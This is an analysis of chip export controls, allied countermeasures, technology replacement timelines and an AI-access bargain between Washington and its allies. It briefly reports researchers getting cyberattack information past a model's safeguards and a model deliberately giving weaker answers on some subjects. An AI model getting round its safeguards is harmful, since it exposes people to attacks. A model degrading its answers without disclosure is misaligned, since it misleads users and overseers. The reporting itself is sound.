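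The Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose Chinese business, and the bill covers etching and deposition tools as well as lithography. Japan resisted in 2024, but it can't use the EU's trade defences and relies on American protection, so it would probably prefer a quiet settlement.

South Korea has less to lose than the Netherlands or Japan and might even gain. Its toolmakers never had the licence exemption that Dutch and Japanese exporters could lose. The exception for existing foreign-owned factories protects the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, but not any new ones. The bill also names two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, that compete with Samsung and SK Hynix. The allies would therefore find it hard to form a joint front on this issue, even before Washington offered any of them a separate deal.

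### The anti-coercion instrument

The EU's strongest legal tool is its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy.

The MATCH Act fits this description closely because it sets a deadline for the Netherlands to adopt certain controls and specifies the consequences of missing it. Washington would reply that it is protecting its security and regulating its own technology. Relevant factors under the regulation include whether the foreign government has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The 150 days of talks would help Washington on the second point.

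The procedure has several stages:

- The Commission examines the measure, normally for no more than four months.
- If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member states sit, to confirm this. The Council has eight weeks, or about ten if it needs longer, and decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries with 65 percent of the EU's population.
- The Commission then tries to negotiate an end to the coercion. The period for deciding whether a response is necessary should normally not exceed six months.
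- If talks fail, the Commission proposes countermeasures. A committee of member states votes on them, and a qualified majority against them would block them.

At that pace the process could take a year. The EU could start as soon as the bill became law, since a threat is enough to open a case. If it began in January 2027 and used all the normal time, the Council would confirm the coercion around the end of June, about a month after the first American deadline. Governments could choose to move faster. But the Netherlands has only about 4 percent of the EU's population, so it would need several large countries to take a risk mainly on ASML's behalf.

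Possible countermeasures include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment and intellectual property. They also include restrictions on exports, which could fill the gap in Dutch export law that Boekestijn concedes. Unlike a dispute about access to AI models, the MATCH Act could therefore give Europe a legal basis for withholding ASML's machines in retaliation.

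Europe would probably try other countermeasures before withholding ASML's machines, because withholding them would hurt the company that the countermeasures were supposed to protect. Limiting American technology companies' access to European public contracts would put more of the cost on Americans.

### The blocking statute

The EU's older tool, the blocking statute of 1996, forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The EU wrote it mainly in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. American export controls on chipmaking equipment aren't in the annex, but the Commission could add them unless the Council or the European Parliament objected. It last added American laws when Washington restored sanctions on Iran in 2018. That change took about two months, much less time than the Anti-Coercion Instrument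 would take.

But speed wouldn't help ASML much. If the Commission added the MATCH Act to the blocking statute, ASML would break European law by cancelling the servicing of a Chinese factory to obey Washington. If it sent its engineers without an American licence, it would break American law and could lose its supply of light sources from Cymer. The blocking statute couldn't protect that supply, because Cymer has to follow American law.

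ASML could give a commercial reason for its decision. In a 2021 case between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company acted to comply with a listed American law, it has to prove otherwise. The court also told judges to consider whether forcing the company to continue would harm it disproportionately.

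ASML's other option is to ask the Commission for permission to obey the American law. The Commission can grant it when disobeying that law would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's, and ASML would have a very strong case. Granting permission would assert Europe's jurisdiction without changing what ASML did, but the Commission might wreck the company if it refused.

The Iranian precedent suggests that the statute would probably not make companies defy Washington. Many large European companies left Iran in 2018 despite the ban on compliance, and SWIFT disconnected a number of Iranian banks. The companies had far more business in America than in Iran. ASML likewise has much more to lose from a break with its American suppliers than from an end to its Chinese sales.

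### What each outcome would show

If Congress exempted the Netherlands from the bill after a specific European threat, especially one that named American companies, that would be stronger evidence of European power than a delay until 2027. A delay could result from Dutch lobbying, but also from the technology industry's opposition or senators' objections to the drafting.

If the bill passed and the allies adopted matching controls before the deadline, that would be good evidence of American strength, at least over sales to China. But the terms the allies got would matter too. Senate Democrats, presenting the Senate bill, quote its co-sponsor Andy Kim on the importance of diplomacy with allies. If Washington had to offer lower tariffs or guaranteed access to AI models to get those controls, the allies would have shown that they could demand something in return for cooperating.

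An allied refusal would be more informative. Washington would then impose its controls, and ASML would have to decide whether to follow them over the Dutch government's protests. Past cases suggest that it would comply. US and European law would conflict directly, as in the 1982 pipeline dispute, only if the Dutch government ordered ASML to keep serving Chinese customers or the European Commission enforced a blocking statute. If Washington then backed down, the allies' bargaining position would look much stronger than it does now.

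The text also allows both sides to avoid that test. An ally doesn't have to copy the American controls if it adopts others with "the same practical effect", and American officials decide whether it has. They could certify somewhat weaker Dutch rules as equivalent, perhaps with servicing licences issued in The Hague. ASML would lose some sales, the Dutch government would keep its licensing role, and Congress would have to decide whether it believed the rules were equivalent.

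## How long each side would need to replace the other's technology

ASML would probably obey the MATCH Act because it has nowhere else to get some of its American parts. An American cut-off would give ASML a bad year if it could replace those parts in six months, but could put it out of business if replacing them took ten years. Replacement time also matters for American AI companies, which rely on logic chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Each side's losses in a breakdown therefore depend heavily on how long it would take to manage without the other.

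After a supplier develops a working substitute, it has to make enough of it, and a chip factory has to qualify it, which means testing it in production until the results are as reliable as before. Chipmakers are very cautious about qualification. SemiAnalysis' *Is Intel shipping tools out of US* describes Intel's "copy exact" practice, under which a new factory gets the same tools that engineers have already proved elsewhere. Partly for this reason, Intel bought Nikon lithography machines for some steps for more than a decade, although ASML sold better ones.

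The caution makes sense because small failure rates compound over many steps. If a chip has to survive 500 critical steps and each succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, about 61 percent of chips will work. If the factory has to use a substitute machine for 100 of those steps, and the substitute succeeds only 99.5 percent of the time, about 41 percent will work. The factory would still run, but it would produce about a third fewer working chips.

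### What the allies would have to replace

Light sources would probably take longest to replace. Cymer's main rival is Gigaphoton, a Japanese company whose lasers already work in some DUV machines, including ASML's. ASML could perhaps move most of its DUV production to Gigaphoton's lasers in one or two years, if Gigaphoton could expand fast enough.

The US technology in EUV machines would be much harder to replace. Gigaphoton built prototype EUV sources in the 2010s but never supplied one for a production machine. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers didn't use EUV in volume until about 2019, largely because the light was too weak for most of that time. A European or Japanese team starting now would know that the design works and could draw on ASML's engineers, so it should need less time, and five to ten years is a reasonable guess.

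The allies are in a better position in etching and deposition because they already have strong suppliers. Tokyo Electron sells both kinds of machine, and the Dutch company ASM International leads in depositing films one layer of atoms at a time. Kokusai Electric and Hitachi High-Tech in Japan and several South Korean companies make others. A factory that already runs both an American and a Japanese machine for the same step could shift work to the Japanese one within months. If it has only the American machine, it would have to develop and test a new process, which would probably take one to two years. Replacing the 11 types of American equipment that had no foreign substitute in 2022 could take longer.

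Replacement suppliers such as Tokyo Electron would also have to fill orders from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix at the same time, on top of their normal business. TSMC's finance chief said in October 2026 that equipment was already in short supply, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the company's earnings call.

**Inspection.** KLA doesn't lead every part of this market. Japan's Lasertec has a near-monopoly on tools that inspect EUV masks using the same wavelength of light as the lithography machine (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, 2026). Hitachi High-Tech makes electron microscopes for measuring circuit patterns. A factory that lost KLA's machines could still process wafers, but it would find faults later and waste more material. It could probably cover the most important checks in one to two years,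 and might need five or more to recover its old yields.

**Design software.** No company outside the United States sells a full set of programs for designing leading-edge chips. Siemens could try to move development of its tools to Germany, but most of the staff and code are in the United States, where export law applies to them. Chinese companies sell programs for parts of the design process.

A new program for physical verification would have to handle a foundry's thousands of rules and agree with what happens on real wafers. AI coding tools might shorten the programming considerably, but not the wait for test wafers, and nobody would risk an expensive chip on a program that had never been used to check one. Because foundries and chip designers work far ahead, even a good program available tomorrow would take about two to four years to affect much of what factories produce. A full replacement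 built from scratch would probably take at least five years.

If an allied government broke openly with Washington, it might let its companies keep using the American programs they already have by bypassing the licence keys. That would preserve current designs and processes, but without updates or support the programs would become less useful with each new process.

**Licensed designs** are easier to replace because the allies have their own. Arm is British, and Global Unichip, a Taiwanese design company affiliated with TSMC, sells circuits that connect a processor to HBM. Adapting such a circuit to a new process means making a test chip, measuring it and correcting the mistakes. Each attempt takes months, so a replacement might take one to three years, though chips already in production wouldn't need one.

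### TSMC in Arizona

The United States has a head start in logic chips because TSMC already makes them there. TSMC's first Arizona factory has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. Nvidia used this generation for its Blackwell processors, but its newer Rubin processors need 3 nanometres.

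TSMC's second Arizona factory will make 3-nanometre chips. The building is complete and workers are installing the machines, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will be almost five years behind. In late 2025, TSMC started volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. It plans trial production of the next generation, A14, in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

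The long-term plan for Arizona is much bigger. TSMC puts the total investment at $265 billion and lists six factories and two packaging plants under its current plans. In July 2026 it announced several more for 2 nanometres and below. Once all of them are built, Arizona should have about 30 percent of the company's capacity in that range. But TSMC also plans 13 factories and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, against five or six abroad, so most of its newest capacity will stay outside the United States for a long time.

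A rough estimate suggests that Arizona could matter sooner than the 30 percent figure implies. TSMC originally planned its first factory there for 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 60 of the large dies used in AI processors. If two-thirds of them worked and the factory made nothing else, it could produce 800,000 dies a month, enough for 400,000 processors with two dies each. In an emergency, Washington could press TSMC to put AI chips ahead of phone chips. The factory could then make millions of AI processors a year, though they would be a generation old.

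Those dies would be of little use without packaging and memory. TSMC's Arizona packaging plants aren't ready, so Arizona dies generally go to Asia to become finished processors. Intel has advanced packaging in New Mexico, and other companies are building plants in the United States. Nvidia would still have to adapt its design to a different packaging method, which could take a year or more.

TSMC also relies on people and knowledge from Taiwan to run its Arizona site. In 2024 the New York Times reported that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. The site now has more than 3,500 employees, and the Taiwanese share has probably fallen as TSMC has hired locally. If Taiwan's government recalled the engineers, the American staff could probably keep an established process running, although with more interruptions. Starting a new one would be much harder, because TSMC develops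 its processes mainly in Taiwan. The site also depends on machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron.

Producing in America also costs more. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points over the next few years. TSMC can afford this with a margin of about 66 percent, so cost is unlikely to stop the expansion.

### Samsung in Texas

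Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, may be the first plant not owned by TSMC or Intel to make 2-nanometre chips in the United States. In November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) reported that a trial run could start in mid-to-late December, with mass production in 2027. The factory's main customer is Tesla, whose AI6 chip is due in the second half of 2027. Samsung started building the factory in 2022 and originally hoped to open it in the second half of 2024.

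Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* recounts that Samsung's Taylor project stalled in 2024 and 2025 because the company reportedly had no committed customers and poor yields on the planned process, so construction wasn't the main cause of the delay. A war-like effort by Washington could supply customers and money but couldn't mandate better yields. The target for Taylor is about 50,000 wafers a month, which would make it a large plant, and Samsung expects a second factory there to reach mass production in 2030.

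Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, would help if Taiwan stopped supplying the United States but South Korea did not. It would help much less in a dispute with Seoul, which could restrict transfers of Samsung's newest processes. The fab also depends on the Netherlands for ASML's EUV machines, which it was preparing to switch on this spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's Taylor Texas fab could herald a breakthrough for the chipmaker*.

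### Intel

Intel is the only American company that both develops and mass-produces leading-edge logic chips in the United States. Intel says its 18A process, which is roughly comparable to other chipmakers' 2-nanometre processes, is in high-volume production in Arizona and Oregon. An improved version, 18A-P, has entered trial production.

So far, Intel mostly makes chips for itself. Its foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while sales between divisions across the company totaled $6.3 billion, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (2026). The foundry lost $1.9 billion in the quarter but cut the cost of its 18A manufacturing process by 40 percent (Hsiao, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026).

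Intel hopes to win more outside customers with its next process, 14A. In October it released version 0.9 of the design kit, which is close to the final version that customers need. It plans to start mass production in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (2026). In its October results, Intel named no new outside customer planning to buy large quantities.

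To move a chip from TSMC to Intel, a customer's engineers would have to redo much of the physical layout using Intel's design rules and circuit blocks. If Nvidia started in January 2027 and took 12 to 24 months, it would have a finished design between January 2028 and January 2029. Manufacturing and testing would add at least several months. Intel could therefore become a serious second source for AI processors around the end of the decade, or somewhat earlier if customers have already been doing this work privately.

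Intel needs ASML even more than its rivals do. According to an Intel release carried by 01net, it already makes some of its Panther Lake laptop processors with ASML's newest High NA machines, which print finer patterns than ordinary EUV. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt High NA until 2030. Intel could help the United States do without TSMC, but it would still need ASML's machines from the Netherlands.

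### Memory and new lithography

Micron gives American buyers an alternative to South Korean HBM, but it makes its HBM memory dies mainly in Japan and Taiwan and stacks most of them in Taiwan. At the end of 2025, it expected a new factory in Idaho to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, and it also plans to bring HBM packaging to the United States. A new memory plant normally needs a year or more to reach high output, so Micron might make a useful amount of HBM in the United States in 2028 or 2029. Replacing SK Hynix and Samsung would take several more plants.

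xLight, one of two American start-ups working on lithography, is building a free-electron laser, which produces light by sending fast electrons through a row of magnets. It hopes to have a prototype working by 2028. xLight wants its laser to supply light to ASML's machines, so if it succeeds, it will compete with Cymer, but the United States will need ASML as much as before.

Substrate has the more ambitious aim of replacing the EUV machine altogether with X-ray lithography. In 2025 it published images of very fine patterns and set a goal of producing chips in 2028. The images suggest that its method can print small features, but a production machine must print them on well over a hundred wafers an hour, align each layer with the last, and do this every day with hardly any defects. ASML took more than a decade to get from experimental machines to that point.

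Even if Substrate's machine worked, its customers would still depend heavily on Japan for resist, coating machines and masks. Lam Research is working on an American alternative to Japanese resist. But as Gilli and colleagues explain, engineers tune the resist, masks and machine to one another over years, so an American replacement for one of them doesn't automatically work with the rest.

### China's attempt to do without foreign tools

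China has been trying to replace American and allied chipmaking technology for longer than anyone else. Its three national chip funds, set up in 2014, 2019 and 2024, raised about 690 billion yuan (close to $100 billion) for the whole industry. Local governments and companies have spent a great deal more.

The results differ widely by type of machine. American controls helped Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools find customers. A policy paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) argues that the controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to drop American tools, and that Chinese factories turned to domestic suppliers and companies from third countries. TSMC and Samsung would turn to some of the same third-country companies.

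Progress in lithography has been much slower. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips without EUV by printing several patterns on top of one another, which Gilli and colleagues describe as uneconomic, hard to expand and prone to defects. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. It could generate EUV light but hadn't produced a working chip. The government was aiming for a working chip by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

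In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied that any had, and no one has published evidence of it. Gilli and colleagues use the case to ask how much China could learn from having such a machine. Engineers could study the parts and some design choices, but they would still lack the experience of making hundreds of thousands of components work together within tolerances often smaller than an atom, and the suppliers who make those components.

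Servicing is another obstacle. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers working in customers' factories. Each trains for almost a year before working on a machine alone, and much of what they know isn't in any manual. For example, one engineer felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose and prevented a failure that would have stopped the machine.

This argument is persuasive about copying a single machine but weaker as a forecast of what China can do over ten or fifteen years, because a country can build up experience at home, and buying the machines it can't yet make gives it time to do so. Gilli and colleagues themselves think China's best option is to skip ahead to a different technology, such as using a particle accelerator as the light source, though they say none of the candidates is close to displacing ASML.

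### Would allies be faster than China?

The allies would have several advantages over China in replacing American technology. They already run the world's best chip factories, so they know what a good machine has to do. They could also buy from each other. South Korea could replace an American etching machine with a Japanese one, whereas China has had to develop many of its own. They would also have less to replace, because ASML, Zeiss and Tokyo Electron would still supply them.

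Allies would also have some disadvantages compared with China. China has had years of warning and kept buying foreign machines while it built its own, whereas an ally might lose American parts all at once. SMIC can tolerate low yields because the government supports it and its Chinese customers can't easily buy elsewhere. TSMC couldn't, since its customers pay for reliable chips and would start looking for another supplier. South Korea or the Netherlands alone probably couldn't match China's spending, though together with Japan they might.

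Allies would therefore probably need less time to replace US etching and deposition tools than China's record suggests. That record is a better guide for EUV light sources and design software, for which the allies have no established alternative supplier.

The same record suggests that the United States would also struggle to replace ASML. American factories have many ASML machines, but operating them doesn't give a company the knowledge to build them. The United States would start far ahead of China because it has Cymer's light-source factory, ASML's plant in Connecticut and Intel's experience with High NA machines. It would still have to replace the German mirrors, the Dutch assembly work and a large part of the supply chain, which would probably take more than ten years.

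### How long existing machines and stocks would last

Losing servicing would affect a factory much sooner than losing access to new machines, especially if it relied on EUV. An EUV machine needs constant adjustment, spare parts and software updates, so its output could begin to fall within weeks if all support stopped. Factories could slow the decline by stripping some machines for parts to keep others running, but no leading-edge factory has had to do this on a large scale, so any exact figure for how fast output would fall would be a guess.

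Control of servicing also matters. If Washington cut off TSMC, engineers from Applied Materials and Lam would leave. ASML's Dutch and Taiwanese engineers could stay, but they would have trouble when they needed EUV light source parts from San Diego. If the Netherlands cut off American factories, ASML's American staff might keep working, perhaps under pressure from Washington, but they would run short of Dutch and German parts.

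Finished AI processors need far less maintenance. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia processors, faulty processors caused 148 interruptions and faulty memory another 72. At that rate, about 9 percent of the processors would have a fault in a year. Permanent losses should be lower, because a restart or repair would fix some of the faults. An American company that couldn't buy another chip would still have most of its computing power after two or three years, although it would fall behind a rival that kept buying. Output at an allied factory without American servicing would probably fall within months.

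If Taipei stopped exports, American buyers would have to rely on the finished processors and memory already in the United States. Companies don't publish enough about those stocks for anyone to estimate how many months they would last. TSMC had 82 days of inventory in the third quarter of 2026, but much of a foundry's inventory consists of unfinished wafers. Most of TSMC's wafers are probably in Taiwan and would stay there.

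### Comparing the times

The estimates below are rough judgements that assume generous government funding and help from other allied states. "Partial" means enough to keep important production going, and "full" means about today's quantity and quality.

| Input lost | Partial replacement | Full replacement | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By the allies** | | | |
| DUV light sources | 6–18 months | 1–3 years | How fast Gigaphoton could expand |
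| EUV light sources | 4–7 years | 5–10 years | How much ASML could reproduce without Cymer |
| Etching and deposition machines | 3–24 months | 2–5 years | Steps with no foreign machine |
| Inspection machines | 1–2 years | 3–7 years | Loss of yield in the meantime |
| Design software | 2–4 years | 5–10 years | Help from AI; access to test wafers |
| Licensed designs | 1–2 years | 1–3 years | Number of circuits each chip needs |
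| **By the United States** | | | |
| Taiwanese logic chips | Some already; more in 1–3 years | 5–10 years | Engineers from Taiwan; Intel's yields |
| Advanced packaging | 1–2 years | 2–5 years | Redesign of processors |
| South Korean HBM | Some already from Micron; US output in 2–3 years | 4–8 years | Micron's plants in Japan and Taiwan |
| EUV machines | 7–12 years | 10–15 years or more | Whether a new method such as Substrate's works |

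The times in the rows shouldn't be added together, because engineers can work on several replacements at once. A factory that lost all its American technology would have to wait for whichever essential item took longest to replace. The harm also depends on how much output is lost and how much the economy relies on it. Suppose a country loses 60 percent of its chip output and recovers steadily over three years. It loses 0.9 years' worth of production. If the United States loses 80 percent of its supply of new AI processors and recovers steadily over five years, it loses two years' worth. The American loss is larger in these invented examples, but chips are a far larger part of Taiwan's or South Korea's economy than of the American one, so the allied country might still be worse off.

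Governments also have limited time to use these dependencies. Ansari thinks concentrated chipmaking makes hardware controls practical, but for a shrinking period. On-chip metering, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. The United States might need about as long to replace most of Taiwan's logic chips.

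Nearly all the shorter times in the table depend on a third country's cooperation. If the United States were in a dispute with Taiwan alone, it could rely on Samsung and Intel for chips and ASML for machines, and would probably recover most of its supply within several years. If the Netherlands and Japan sided with Taiwan, new American factories would have trouble getting the equipment they need to open. South Korea could cope with losing American etching machines only if Japan let its companies supply replacements, and the United States would be pressing Japan not to.

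## Whether power over chips carries over to a bargain on frontier AI

In most of the disputes so far, Washington asked allies to give up customers. Losing ASML's Chinese sales, for example, would mainly hurt ASML and its suppliers. An ally that promised not to train frontier models would lose very little at first, because hardly any ally is training one. The harm would come later, if the country needed its own model and had nobody who could build it.

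A country that promises not to build its own frontier model gives up more if the American supplier is unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American models are worth 100 to a country and a weaker home-made one would be worth 40. If American access is certain, the ability to build a model at home adds nothing. If there is a one-in-five chance of a lasting cut-off, that ability is worth 8, and at even odds it is worth 20. The less reliable Washington looks, the more it has to offer in return for the promise.

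Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that the race middle powers can win is to put frontier AI to good use in their economies and governments. An ally that agrees with them would give up little by not training its own models, provided its access to frontier AI was secure. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take that access away.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

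Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They have similar technical foundations, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. Anthropic gave the public only Fable 5, which has extra safety restrictions, and gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of the company's models. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that a selective ban was impractical because customers of all nationalities share the same cloud service. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that day and left its older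 ones running.

The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, the same tool BIS used to stop design software sales to China in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, an odd basis for an order that applied equally to Canadians and the Dutch.

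It is also doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never receive the model's weights or code. BIS had already said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Commerce could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its replies. But the export rules don't treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Lawfare, however, writing before the letter was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

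An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, including foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards that send some cybersecurity questions to an older model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that access began to return on 1 July.

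The weak legal basis did little to help allies, because the models disappeared within hours and the first lawsuit took eleven days. Allied governments also had no company of their own to instruct, since Anthropic and its models are American. That is a problem for Leicht's earlier suggestion that allies sign access deals with AI companies rather than with Washington. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified but still complied the same day. A contract with the Dutch government might have given it a claim for compensation, but wouldn't have kept the models available.

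### How allies reacted

Allied politicians mostly called for self-reliance. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that within four days the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would get a tool based on models from the French company Mistral. "France must have its own tools," he said. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and that Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for AI sovereignty.

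Much of this was campaign talk, and a civil-service tool is far from a frontier model. But a government that has just told voters it needs its own AI will find it hard to sign a promise never to build the most advanced kind. The order therefore made Washington's threat more believable and made it harder to win support for a voluntary bargain.

### The November rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced new limits on who may rent AI chips. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because, according to a footnote, an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced the older term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an advanced AI chip. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than any human.

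Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips can rent time on them in other countries. Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses these chips to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another place under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 processor, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Those chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers. The rule therefore covers customers much smaller than a frontier laboratory.

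BIS also threatens governments. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower standing in the US export control system, or penalties on companies. A Dutch or Korean government that protected a data centre from American investigators would put its whole chip industry at risk.

The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting one other senior official. Companies with American parents don't need these licences if they file reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips that a Malaysian company would need a licence to buy.

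If BIS put the Netherlands on that list, the Dutch could keep using American AI in American-owned data centers but would need US permission to build much of their own. That would be close to the bargain in question, except that Washington would impose it and give nothing in return. BIS says it chose the five because of the risk that chips would reach China, and there is no sign that it plans to add a chipmaking state. But Thailand, one of the five, is a treaty ally, so an alliance doesn't guarantee an exemption.

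### Checking the promises

A promise to stop selling lithography machines is fairly easy to check, because the machines are huge and few. Dylan cites reports that ASML shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. Even so, the American and Dutch governments disagreed about what the Dutch had promised. One former American official said the commitment was "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced".

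A promise not to train frontier models is harder to check, because inspectors have to know what the processors are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. It is harder to show that the chips aren't being used for a large training run. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of that work on computers that both sides trust.

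Suppose South Korea declares 50,000 H100-class processors and promises not to use more than 10^26 operations on any model. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the processors could perform that many operations in about two months. To rule out a violation over a year, inspectors would have to account for at least 84 percent of the processors' time.

Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 processors could have fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to users, but not the updates that a large training run needs to exchange. This limit would suit an ally that wants to run American models and has promised not to train rivals to them. They think it needs only minor changes to existing technology, though most of the methods in their report would take years to develop.

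The American side of the bargain may be harder to check than it looks. The Dutch would notice immediately if a model stopped working, but they might not notice if it got worse. When Anthropic first released Fable 5, the model gave deliberately weaker answers about how to build powerful AI. After it came back, users complained about restrictions on basic biology and routine coding. Americans faced these limits too, and some were for safety. But a provider that can weaken a model's answers on certain subjects could also weaken them for users in certain countries.

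The allies also couldn't tell whether Americans had better models that weren't for sale, so they could check a promise of "every model on sale in the United States" but not a promise of "the best model there is". In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht warns that state-run AI projects might not share their abilities even with close allies. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht worried about what a country could do with a lead of two, three or six months.

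### When the leverage runs out

Either side might keep its word only while the other still had leverage. Suppose that a halt in Korean memory would at first cost the United States 10 units a year, and that this rate would fall steadily to zero over five years as American factories replaced the supply. The total loss would be 25 units. If Washington could gain 15 units by breaking its promise to Seoul, it would do better to keep the promise. By 2030 the replacement might take only two years, which would reduce the loss to 10 units. Washington would then gain more than it lost by breaking the promise, and Seoul can work this out before it signs.

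American leverage might grow in the meantime. Once an ally's banks, hospitals and factories run on American models, losing access to those models would do more damage. Many engineers who could have built an alternative would by then have moved abroad or into other work. Better AI could also help American companies replace foreign chip technology sooner.

Open-weight models, by contrast, reduce Washington's leverage, because an ally that can download one nearly as good as the frontier models has less to fear. The ally might then regret having promised not to train its own, but it wouldn't be helpless.

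For the most extreme case, Forethought suggests that middle powers keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances very quickly, then use it to make sure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. A commitment built into the model could still hold after a memory factory had lost its value. Scher and Thiergart consider a related idea, AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They thought in 2024 that a few years of research would probably make this work for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones, so a Korean negotiator could hardly accept such a commitment in return for concessions today.

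A simpler protection is to make the ally's promise short. If Seoul expects its memory chips to matter for another five years, it can promise not to train frontier models for three years and then ask for new terms.

### Would the allies act together?

Brookings argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". Carney has called for a coalition of Britain, Canada, European countries, South Korea and Japan that would share computing power and use its companies' place in the supply chain as leverage. Judith Dada's list of assets to pool, which guywj adopts, also includes German industrial data and British security expertise.

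Neither plan includes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced logic chips. Bringing it in would anger China and require Taipei to confront the United States, the one country that might help defend it. The other three states also depend on American protection, to different degrees.

| State | American protection | Other protection | What Washington could offer it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
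| Taiwan | Arms, and possible help in a war; no treaty | Nothing comparable | Faster arms deliveries |
| South Korea | Defence treaty, troops, nuclear umbrella | Strong army, but no other nuclear ally | Longer permission to supply its plants in China |
| Japan | Defence treaty, troops, nuclear umbrella | Strong navy, but no other nuclear ally | A lasting exemption for its toolmakers |
| Netherlands | NATO | European allies, two with nuclear weapons | Looser terms for ASML under the MATCH Act |

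Taiwan and South Korea would therefore be the most likely to drop out, and an embargo would work slowly without them. If each of the four independently had an 80 percent chance of holding out for six months, there would be a 41 percent chance that all four did. In practice, one defection would probably lead to others.

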